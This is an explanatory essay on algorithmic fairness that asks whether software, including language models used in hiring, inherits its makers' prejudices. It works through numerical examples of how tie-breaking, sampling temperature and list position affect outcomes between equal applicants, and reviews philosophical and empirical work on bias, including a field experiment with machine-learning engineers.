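# Do AI Systems Inherit Their Makers' Prejudices? Bias in Choices Between Equal Options

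## How an automated system picks between two equal options

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or selects people or things, often with no human review of individual cases. Employers use these systems to sift job applications, US courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and US hospitals use them to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Some organisations now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this kind of work. Critics often say that these systems inherit their makers' prejudices, meaning attitudes for or against a group that are held without adequate grounds. Others reply that a program has no attitudes and only processes data.

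The dispute is hard to settle when candidates differ in merit, because almost any result can then pass as a judgement of merit. Suppose instead that Anna and Mark apply for the same job with the same qualifications, years of experience and test results, and the employer's software picks Anna. A difference in merit cannot explain that result. The cause might have been the sex that her first name implies, a pattern in the text that the software learned from, or just her place at the top of the list.

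### What makes two applicants equal

Anna and Mark live at different addresses and write different cover letters. According to the encyclopedia article *Equality, Moral and Social*, two objects outside mathematics are never equal in all respects, "only in all relevant respects". A relevant attribute is a feature that ought to count for the decision, such as experience for a job. Two options are equal, or tied, when they do not differ in any relevant attribute. Sex and race are protected attributes, which by law or ethics should not decide the outcome. A first name is a proxy because it reveals a protected attribute without stating it.

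The data alone don't determine which attributes are relevant. Suppose Mark spent two years at home with a small child and later worked long enough to match Anna's total experience. Given the same two CVs, an employer who values unbroken service will rank Anna higher, while one who counts only total years will rank them equally. The rule that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls it empty until someone says which features make two cases alike. Computer scientists had the same problem when they tried to program "individual fairness", the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly. According to *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), the biggest practical barrier is that each task needs its own measure of similarity. The paper proposes having a fair-minded human "arbiter" judge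 who is similar to whom, then using an algorithm to extend those judgements to new cases.

Measurement is also a problem, because no one can observe merit directly. People infer it, as they infer socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, from things they can observe, and the inference can be wrong for one person and right for another. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from the British benefits system Universal Credit, which totalled each claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Two claimants with the same wages could therefore look unequal because they were paid on different dates.

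### Choosing and picking

Suppose the measuring has gone well and the two applicants really are tied. "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of taking one option over another. People choose between options when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a phrase the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. They pick when their preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours either option. Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of identical ones. Leibniz had held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", and Ullmann-Margalit agrees that the guest cannot choose a candy for a reason, but the guest still takes one.

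Ullmann-Margalit points out that ties of this sort are not always trivial, and they are more common than the candy example suggests. Few objects are identical, but Pettigrew explains in a review of her collected essays, *Normal Rationality*, that people often know of no difference between two options, or know only of differences that do not affect their value. Two strong applicants for one post can easily be tied in this way.

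Stone (2011) argues in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons don't settle a choice, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Often that process is a habit, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup from the shelf. Pettigrew points to Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's conclusion that an observer who sees a shopper take the left-hand can a hundred times should not infer a preference for it. The shopper adopted the rule because the cans were all the same to her. A perfectly regular result in ties is therefore weak evidence about anyone's attitudes, even when the result is always a man or always a woman.

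The distinction between choosing and picking also applies to software, although a program has no reasons of its own. Its users do, and the relevant attributes of the options express those reasons. A system chooses when relevant attributes account for the result, and it picks when something else does. A shopper who knows that two cans are alike changes how she decides, but most software runs the same calculation whether the options are tied or far apart. Unless a programmer wrote a separate rule for ties, the output doesn't show whether relevant attributes or something else accounted for the result.

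### How a scoring model settles a tie

A scoring model takes a set of facts about a person, typically multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. A training procedure uses past records to find the weights that best predict a target, the quantity that stands in for what the users want to know. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, works roughly this way. According to Jacobs and Wallach, a regression model combines measurements of factors such as criminal history and drug involvement into a score, which the software converts to a number from one to ten. The target is a new arrest within two years, which is not quite the same as a new offence.

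To fill one job, the software sorts the applicants by score and selects the first. If the inputs contain only relevant attributes, two equally qualified applicants, Anna and Mark, get identical scores. When they tie for first place, the result depends on how the sorting routine handles ties. Many routines keep tied entries in their original order, so the job goes to whoever applied first, or to whoever comes first alphabetically if the file was saved that way. The programmer's choice of routine therefore settles ties, even if the programmer never considered them.

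If the inputs contain anything else, such as a postcode or the length of the cover letter, the scores will hardly ever match exactly. Anna might get 71.304 and Mark 71.301. A sort would then rank Anna above Mark, just as it would if she led by thirty points. Rounding the scores to a ten-step scale would remove the difference, but it would also hide real differences between other applicants and again leave the sorting routine to break the tie.

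### How a language model settles a tie

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Aboulalaâ (2026) describes the calculation in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. When the prompt describes two applicants, Anna and Mark, and asks for a name, the tokens that matter are "Anna" and "Mark", so the model in effect gives each applicant a probability.

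A second operation turns the probabilities into an answer. The software can either sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, or take the token with the highest probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats both as versions of one procedure. Taking the top token puts all the weight on it, while sampling spreads the weight across tokens but still favours those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how widely sampling spreads the weight. Users of a finished product often do not know which method or temperature is in use.

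The scores come from training, which has several stages. The network's parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, engineers run a very large collection of text through the network and adjust the parameters to raise the probability it gives to the words that actually come next. GPT-3, a 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, none of them set by hand. As Aboulalaâ stresses, a high probability after this stage means that a continuation is typical of the text, not necessarily that it is correct. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not learned to follow instructions.

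Post-training shapes how the model answers. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) describes the usual process. Engineers first train the base model on examples of good answers, written by human annotators and, increasingly, by earlier models. They may then tune the model to people's preferences. Annotators typically compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a reward model to predict those marks, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

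The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which consists of standing instructions that its software places before each request. The prompt changes the context from which the network computes its scores, but not the network's parameters. A sentence in the prompt about fairness, or about the kind of colleague the firm is looking for, can therefore shift the gap between Anna's and Mark's scores, as can any of the training stages.

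### A cue worth 0.10

How much a small leaning matters depends heavily on the last step, and a worked example makes this plain. The convenient unit is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Zero means fifty-fifty. For two options the log-odds are simply the difference between their scores. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so if merit contributes equally to Anna's score and to Mark's, it cancels. (Contributions inside a real network do not add up this neatly. The example simplifies.)

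If an irrelevant cue, such as her first name, adds 0.10 to Anna's score, her probability of being chosen becomes 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.10), or about 0.525. Over 10,000 such ties, each between an applicant with the cue and one without it, the applicant with the cue would win about 5,250. The system divides the scores by the temperature before softmax converts them to probabilities, so a lower temperature widens the gap between the two applicants' chances.

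| How the software settles the tie | Effective log-odds | Probability for the favoured applicant | Expected wins in 10,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 5,250 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 5,498 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 7,311 |
| Top answer | does not apply | 1 | 10,000 |

Every row describes the same model. In the first row, an employer who reviewed a hundred ties would expect the favoured group to win 52 or 53 of them, which could easily be luck. In the last row, the favoured group wins every tie. Someone who saw only those results might suspect a strong prejudice, although the 0.10 is the same as in the first row.

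If Mark has a relevant extra qualification worth 1.0 in log-odds, his probability is 0.731 without the cue and 0.711 with the cue against him, so he is the top answer either way. Under the top-answer rule, a cue of 0.10 can decide every tie, but between unequal applicants it can change the winner only when the gap in merit is smaller than 0.10. If the gaps in a pool of cases were spread evenly from −2 to +2, that would be one case in forty.

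*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each option so that an application can act on the top one. On yes-or-no decisions, five of the six favoured women by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, but swapping the gender changed only 1 to 3.5 per cent of each model's top answers. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the cases were not close.

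The favoured group gets its 10,000 wins only if no other irrelevant influence is stronger than the name. Position in the list is an obvious candidate for such an influence, since Rozado's models picked the first-listed person 57.2 per cent of the time when the outcome was favourable. Suppose that being listed first adds 0.30 to a person's score and the name still adds 0.10. The top answer is then always the person listed first, and if the order is random, each group wins half the ties. The preference for the name no longer shows in the results, but it remains in the scores, and sampling at temperature 1 would give the favoured group about 5,244 wins. An audit that counted only top answers would miss this preference, and if a programmer later corrected the position effect, the name would decide the ties again.

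Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes picking from randomizing, and the software's two settings match that distinction fairly well. Sampling is randomizing with slightly uneven odds. Taking the top answer is closer to picking, like the shopper taking the left-hand can, except that nobody adopted the rule and it applies wherever the model is used. A hundred hiring managers who break ties by whim will have different whims, which partly offset one another. TypeSafe AI, which makes one of the models Havinga tested, serves all its customers with the same weights, so a leaning in those weights would tilt all their ties in the same direction.

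As a partial check, some makers provide a confidence figure and advise that applications not act when it falls below a threshold. For two options, TypeSafe's figure equals twice the top probability minus one, and the company's example threshold is 0.5. Anna's probability of 0.525 gives a confidence of 0.05, so an application using this threshold would leave the tie for someone or something else to settle. It would also not act on Mark's probability of 0.731, which gives a confidence of 0.46, even though one applicant really was better in that case.

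## Prejudice, statistical bias, values and accident: four things that can decide a tie

Four things can settle a tie between Anna and Mark: somebody's prejudice, a bias the software learned from data, a value its makers chose on purpose, and accident. Any of these could make Anna's first name add 0.10 to her score. The effect on the score would be the same, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to remove the leaning or know who is to blame for it.

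### Where an unequal choice can come from

Prejudice belongs to a person. A programmer who thinks women make poor engineers could write a rule that gives every tie between a man and a woman to the man, and a manager could put the same idea into a system prompt.

A program can learn a bias that nobody wrote into it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson shows this in *Algorithmic Bias* with a toy program that classifies people as good or bad with computers. The programmer supplies examples of people, each with an age and a label. To classify a newcomer, the program finds the five people closest in age and uses the majority label. The code contains no rule about older people. But if most of the older people in the examples are labeled bad with computers, the program will label an older newcomer the same way, even if she is good with them.

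Johnson describes three ways the examples could come to look like that. The programmer might have collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. Whoever labelled them might have been prejudiced and marked capable older people as incapable. Or the sample and labels might be sound, and older people in that society might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how it has treated them. Only the prejudiced labelling passes on the attitude of someone who worked on the program.

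In statistics, "bias" means a systematic gap between an estimate and a standard, and the term implies no moral judgment. An accurate average isn't biased in that sense, but it can still mislead when used to break a tie. If Anna is older than Mark and both have passed the same computer test, the average computer skill of people her age is irrelevant unless the test fails to measure some relevant skill.

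A company may also decide deliberately what should break a tie. It might prefer the applicant who lives nearer, or the one from a group underrepresented in its workforce. The makers can state such a value and give reasons for it, though other people may reject those reasons. But they don't state all their values. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that some aspects of an algorithm's design are inherently value-laden, so a firm can't keep its values out just by having no written policy on ties.

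Accident covers the remaining cases, where the cause has no social meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A system trained on those records might give the next Jamila a lower score, although her name has nothing to do with repayment. (If the name predicts default because it signals race, this is a learned bias.) Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose argument the entry reports, think that such arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself but becomes one when every lender uses the same tool, or tools trained on the same flawed data, because then Jamila cannot borrow anywhere.

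An accident can also have a social effect. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recounts how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. The great majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In US census data from 2000, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. Stinson contrasts the Toronto case with a university exam hall where nearly all of the 80 or so students in the Z section were Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting did not disadvantage them. A sorting routine that settles ties between job applicants by surname is more like the Toronto schools than the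 exam hall, because the applicant who loses the tie does not get the job.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias

"Bias in Computer Systems" (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) provides the standard classification. It treats morally significant bias as unfair discrimination and sorts it by origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system does, either in society or in the system's designers, who may not be aware of it. Technical bias comes from how the system works. Examples include a screen too small to show every option and the misuse of pseudo-random number generators, which programs use to choose at random. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for instance when people who cannot read have to follow its written instructions.

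The category of preexisting bias is too broad for the question of inherited prejudice. It covers both a programmer's contempt for women and a social pattern that reaches the program through data, even if the programmer has no contempt for anyone. Under this scheme, a deliberate preference between equal options counts as bias only if it is unfair, which is what people dispute.

Stinson finds that some cases fit all three categories. Street Bump was a phone app that detected bumps during car rides and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. It was meant to make repairs fairer, but failed because richer neighbourhoods had more smartphones. The unequal ownership of phones was preexisting, the dependence on phones was technical, and the mismatch between expected and actual users was emergent. Stinson suggests instead asking separately who is responsible and where in the system the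 bias is. It can be in the choice of problem, the data, the algorithm, the model or the use. Responsibility comes in degrees. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who is unaware of a risk they ought to know about is negligent. Stinson places the Toronto boards in a grey area because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the delay.

In Toronto, the bias came from using alphabetical order for that task. The children's surnames were correct, so there was nothing in the data to fix. This challenges a popular view among AI researchers, expressed in 2020 by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased.

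### Can a program be prejudiced?

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes philosophers, among them Thomas Scanlon and Richard Arneson, who locate the wrong of discrimination in the decision-maker's mental states, such as animosity or a settled preference for one group. If they are right, and software has no such states, software cannot discriminate wrongfully, however lopsided its results. Binns suggests two ways this view could still apply. The makers may have built the bias in on purpose or negligently overlooked it. And a model trained on many past human decisions may be open to the same criticism as a committee, if prejudice shaped those decisions. Binns concludes that, apart from such cases, accounts based on mental states do not transfer naturally to algorithms, though an algorithm's results may still be wrong for other reasons.

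*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) does not assume that a bias has to be a mental state. In its example, Mary applies to graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought, rejects her. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary unsuitable for reasons she never articulates. MatGPT, a program trained on the records of past students, also rejects her, because most of its successful examples are men. All three move from Mary's sex to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, and Johnson calls whatever makes that step a bias, whether it is a belief, an unconscious association or a measure of similarity. A fourth evaluator, Dr. R, looks only at test scores and never learns Mary's sex. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks there is a case for calling Dr. R's method biased as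 well.

Bias in this sense can be useful. Evidence usually leaves several conclusions open, and a bias steers a person or system towards one of them. People, for example, interpret what they see as if light came from above. Johnson applies the idea to Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay and will starve unless something makes it choose one. On this view, every systematic tie-breaker is a bias, even the shopper's habit of taking the left-hand can, and showing which biases are bad requires a further argument.

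Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* includes that further argument in its definition of bias. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or, in a second, innocuous sense, from a standard of correctness. A coin that departs from fifty-fifty is biased in the innocuous sense. *Comments on Kelly* (Berker, 2025) argues against positing an innocuous sense. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every charge of bias is relative to something, which people often leave unstated.

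This dispute is partly about a word. Johnson doesn't think MatGPT despises women, and Binns doesn't think its lack of contempt would make Mary's rejection acceptable. Stinson separately objects that Johnson's earlier work considers biased data but leaves out bias in the algorithm itself. A program can be biased relative to a stated norm, but calling it prejudiced adds a claim about attitudes, which lopsided results don't support.

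### Four hard cases

An unprejudiced team can build a system that disfavours a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisers wanted it shown without regard to gender, but more men than women saw it. The researchers hypothesised that other advertisers had outbid it for women's attention. If so, a woman and a man equally interested in engineering had unequal chances of seeing the advertisement because of an auction, not because its makers were prejudiced.

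A system may not act on its maker's prejudice, even when the maker meant it to. Suppose a programmer who dislikes women writes a rule that gives exact ties to the man, but the scores never match exactly, so the rule never runs. If a colleague later rounds the scores, ties become common and women start losing them. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the makers' own position, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the system enacts. Luck can also keep a biased method from producing a biased result. A Public Discourse discussion of Kelly's book describes an imaginary pollster who interviews only people from one small Californian city, which happens to be perfectly representative of the United States.

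Many of the models in Rozado's experiments preferred whichever applicant was listed first. That is a systematic departure from equal chances, so both Johnson and Kelly could call it a bias. If the order is random, the preference doesn't put either sex at a disadvantage. Anna, listed second, can complain as an applicant, but she can complain as a woman only if the employer lists applicants in an order that tends to put men first.

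A company that deliberately favours an underrepresented group among equals can do so without hostility towards the people who lose, but it still lets a protected attribute decide. US discrimination lawyers call this disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, whatever the motive. A rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one protected group without sufficient justification (British lawyers call this indirect discrimination). The Toronto boards' alphabetical order is an example of disparate impact without disparate treatment, if nothing justified it. Whether the company's policy is also a bias depends on the norm used to judge it. The policy departs from the norm that sex should never affect an outcome, but it may comply with a norm that employers should repair past exclusion.

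### The standard for individuals

The norm that sex should never affect an outcome can be put as an equation. Let *x* stand for a person's relevant attributes, *a* for a protected attribute, *a′* for a different value of it, and *f* for the system. Equal treatment then requires that

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a′*).

If Anna's application arrived under a man's name, with everything else unchanged, her chances should stay the same.

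In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) state a more general condition. They assume a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 (alike) to 1 (entirely different). The system gives each person a probability for each possible outcome. The distance between two people's probabilities must be no greater than the distance between the people. One way to calculate the distance between probabilities is to add up the absolute differences for each outcome and halve the total.

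Tied applicants are at distance 0, so their probabilities must be identical. A fair coin toss passes, although one applicant still loses. With a cue worth 0.10 and sampling at temperature 1, Anna is chosen with probability 0.525 and Mark with 0.475, a difference of 0.05. If the software takes the top answer, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and the difference is 1, the largest possible. The condition also rules out a system that always picks the first name on a fixed list. Such a system satisfies the equation, since changing Anna's sex changes nothing, but it gives two equal people very different chances, which shuffling the list would fix.

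Both standards assume that the relevant attributes can be separated from the protected one. Deleting the field for sex formally satisfies the equation but leaves proxies in place, such as attendance at a women's college. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that a program that rewards mathematics degrees is not really unaware of sex, because society steers men into mathematics and women away from it. Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can still study the effect of signals of sex, such as a first name. A more demanding test, which Binns describes, is whether a woman would have got the same result had she been born a man, which might have changed her degree as well as her name.

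### The standard for groups, with numbers

Group standards compare rates across groups. One, statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group gets the outcome. Others compare error rates, such as the false positive rate, which in hiring is the share of unsuitable applicants who get the job.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 70 posts. In both groups, 80 per cent of applicants with a strong CV would do the job well, and 20 per cent of those with a weak CV would. Group 1 has 50 strong CVs and Group 2 has 20, so the base rate, meaning the share who would do the job well, is 50 per cent in Group 1 and 32 per cent in Group 2. The employer hires everyone with a strong CV.

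| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Hired people who do the job well | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Capable applicants who are hired | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who are hired | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

Everyone with the same CV gets the same result, and people hired from either group are equally likely to do the job well. Yet a capable person has an 80 per cent chance of being hired in Group 1 and only 50 per cent in Group 2. To hire 35 from each group, the employer would have to reject 15 people with strong CVs from Group 1 and hire 15 with weak CVs from Group 2, which would reduce the expected number of good workers from 56 to 47. A lottery among all 200 applicants would equalise the hiring rate and both error rates, but then 50 per cent of those hired from Group 1 would do the job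 well, compared with 32 per cent from Group 2.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for assessing defendants, had the same form. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The two findings are compatible. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 80 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who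 turn out negative do too. In the example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are calibrated, but capable applicants average 0.68 in Group 1 and 0.50 in Group 2. The theorem also applies when people do the scoring.

### What an exact tie changes

Now suppose there are only 14 posts, and the 70 applicants with strong CVs are tied for them. Within this pool the base rate is 80 per cent in both groups, so the theorem's obstacle is gone. A lottery gives each applicant a 20 per cent chance, satisfies the standard for individuals and, on average, equalises every rate within the pool.

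The lottery doesn't equalise hiring rates among all applicants. It will hire about ten people from Group 1 and four from Group 2, because more of Group 1 reached the pool. The employer could reserve seven posts for each group without losing quality, since the expected number of good workers is 11.2 either way. But then an applicant with a strong CV would have a 14 per cent chance of being hired in Group 1 and a 35 per cent chance in Group 2, so *f*(*x*, *a*) would no longer equal *f*(*x*, *a′*). More generally, according to *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), the most accurate predictor that achieves statistical parity typically has to adjust for group membership. In a tie, this adjustment doesn't reduce accuracy, but it still treats applicants with the same CV differently depending on their group.

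Two options may also seem equal when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of former employers who call women unreliable for absences they would forgive in men. If Anna and Mark have equally good references from such employers, Anna is probably more reliable, and a system that treats the references as equal puts her at a disadvantage.

### Treating people alike or correcting for disadvantage

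Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man is then refused an interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. He did nothing to cause the imbalance, and his qualifications might otherwise have got him the interview. The case for treating individuals alike rests largely on complaints of this kind. Dwork and colleagues add that statistical parity can be blatantly unfair to individuals. An employer could achieve it by choosing members of a group at random, passing over better-qualified people, some of them from the same group. The complaint is weaker in a tie, though it still has some force. Nobody in the pool of 70 was entitled to a post, but reserving seven posts for each group cuts a Group 1 applicant's chance from 20 per cent to 14 per cent.

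The case for correction starts from how the pool came about. Hellman argues that a decision based on accurate data can compound an earlier injustice, and that this is a moral reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports David Grant's point that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict success, so capable people among them struggle to show their ability. In the example, half of Group 2's capable applicants have weak CVs, compared with a fifth of Group 1's. Capable applicants with weak CVs never reach the tie, so neither a lottery nor reserved posts at that stage can help them. The reserved posts go to members of Group 2 who already have strong CVs.

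Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise called "fair affirmative action", which imposes statistical parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible. Binns thinks the two standards do not conflict in principle. On this view, they express the same moral concerns and seem to clash because people do not state their assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness. An employer who believes that Group 2 had worse access to training has a reason to look beyond the CVs, while one who believes that the gap reflects free choices has less reason to.

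Stating those assumptions would probably settle many disputes, but not all. Two people can agree on the whole history of Group 2's disadvantage and still disagree about whether Mark, who had no part in it, should have a smaller chance of the job. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) seeks a resolution over time, through collective efforts to remove the inequalities that affect such decisions. If Group 2 came to have 50 strong CVs as well, a plain lottery for the 14 posts would select about seven people from each group, and every applicant in it would have the same chance.

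## Does a programmer's prejudice pass into the program?

A program can treat equal people unequally even though nobody who built it wished anyone ill. The claim that programs inherit their makers' prejudices is more specific, because it is about causes. It implies that if the makers had held different attitudes, the program would have picked differently. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The people who build a system hold biases for or against certain groups.
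2. Building the system leaves them choices that nobody has settled in advance.
3. Their biases steer those choices.
4. The choices change whom the system favours.

Suppose a programmer writing a program to screen CVs thinks of engineers as men and has to decide which hobbies should count as signs of technical interest. He includes model railways and leaves out knitting, although both take patience and an eye for pattern. If Mark builds model railways, Anna knits, and they are otherwise tied, the program picks Mark. Without the programmer's choice of hobbies, each would have had an even chance.

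All four premises have to be true of the same choice. If the programmer's view of women affects only the stock photographs on the login page, it doesn't affect the ranking. The argument also depends on what "bias" means. Designer bias includes the builders' assumptions and priorities as well as their prejudices. It is much easier to show that a company's priorities shape its software than to show that its programmers' prejudices do.

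### Biased people with choices to make

Hardly anyone disputes that some programmers are biased, and there is evidence from the industry. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a platform for software engineers. Women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were on average 12 per cent of a standard deviation lower than men's. The gap is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 53 times in 100. Automated measures of how well people coded explained only half of the gap. The other half could be bias, or it could reflect things those measures miss, such as how clearly someone explains a solution.

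Builders also choose what a model should predict, whose records it should learn from, which facts about a person it may use and what score is high enough. But the programmer often makes only some of these choices. An engineer who receives a data file, a target and a deadline has much less freedom than the manager who chose the target, so the attitudes that matter most may not be the programmer's.

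### A choice with no right answer

Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen (2021), in *Studying human-to-computer bias transference*, tested whether people's backgrounds influence a choice that their instructions leave open. They asked about 300 people to imagine programming a children's game. A vertical line divides the board, with the letters A, E and F on the left and B, C, D and G on the right. The player has to place the letter H, and the program gives a reward for a correct placement. The researchers deliberately didn't specify which side was correct, and either answer is defensible, so participants had to choose between equal options.

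Participants mostly gave one of three reasons. Some put H on the left to make four letters on each side. Others put it on the left because it has straight lines, like A, E and F. A third group saw a sequence (one letter on the left, three on the right, two on the left, four on the right) and put H on the right. Psychology students were more likely to mention balance, and computer science students were more likely to mention a sequence. Across the 71 answers compared, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

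Background may not explain all of the difference, because the two groups took the survey under different conditions. The computer science students did it in a lecture hall as part of a logic course and could choose from a list of ready-made explanations. The psychology students had no such list and answered wherever they liked.

The researchers also tried to create a leaning during the experiment by having some participants read, before the task, about a philosopher whose life was full of "harmony and balance". Of these participants, 43 per cent later gave balance as their reason, compared with 28 per cent of those who read a neutral version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

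Johansen and colleagues' study found some support for the idea that people fall back on habits they already have when their instructions don't tell them what to choose. But nobody in the study wrote any code, and a taste for symmetry isn't a prejudice. Johansen and colleagues also say that they did not study racial or gender bias.

### Four hundred engineers and a maths test

The main direct test of whether programmers' biases get into their programs is a 2019 field experiment. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers each to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical facts on a job application. Most were attending a bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The researchers hired another 60 freelancers online. The bootcamp participants were fairly inexperienced,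 but 31 per cent had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

The maths scores came from a survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each engineer's program predicted the scores of 20,000 people who were not in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew these people's real scores, so they could measure the errors exactly.

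They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Skewed sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples |

The trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program that learns from such a sample will find a stronger link between sex and maths ability than exists in the population.

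The test also included pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, a method called a paired swap test. The programs had direct access to each person's gender, so the researchers did not need to signal it with first names. If a program predicted 270 points for the woman and 275 for the man, only gender could account for the difference.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Engineers who received the representative sample wrote less biased programs, and a third of this benefit came from how they worked. They spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers also randomized. The engineers' behaviour therefore affected the result, but through a change in their effort rather than their attitudes.

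If attitudes pass into code, engineers with weaker stereotypes should write less biased programs. The researchers found no evidence of less biased code from female engineers, engineers from minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers.

This result is weaker than the one about data. The researchers could show that the data caused the difference because they assigned it at random, which they couldn't do with prejudice. Men and women may also have held the same stereotype and passed it on equally, in which case comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The implicit bias scores address this problem only if they measure the attitudes that affect how someone writes a program. The team's four-page workshop summary gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so it can't rule out a small effect, which could still decide ties.

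### More accurate but no less biased

The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. The difference is easiest to see in the standard formula for prediction error:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means how far the predictions are from the true values on average, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. Suppose that programs put women's scores 5 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and cuts the standard deviation to 8 points, the error falls to 25 + 64 = 89, even though the programs still put women's scores 5 points too low on average.

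Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it didn't follow its advice and wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

The mix of people in a team had a similar effect on accuracy. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes. This affects what a team gains by averaging its members' predictions. If two sets of errors have the same variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the averaged error is

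*σ*²(1 + *ρ*) / 2.

As an illustration, if the errors of two equally good predictions have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the predictions removes only 10 per cent of the error variance, compared with 40 per cent if the correlation is 0.2. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging predictions across genders improved performance because it combined predictions that were equally good but wrong about different people.

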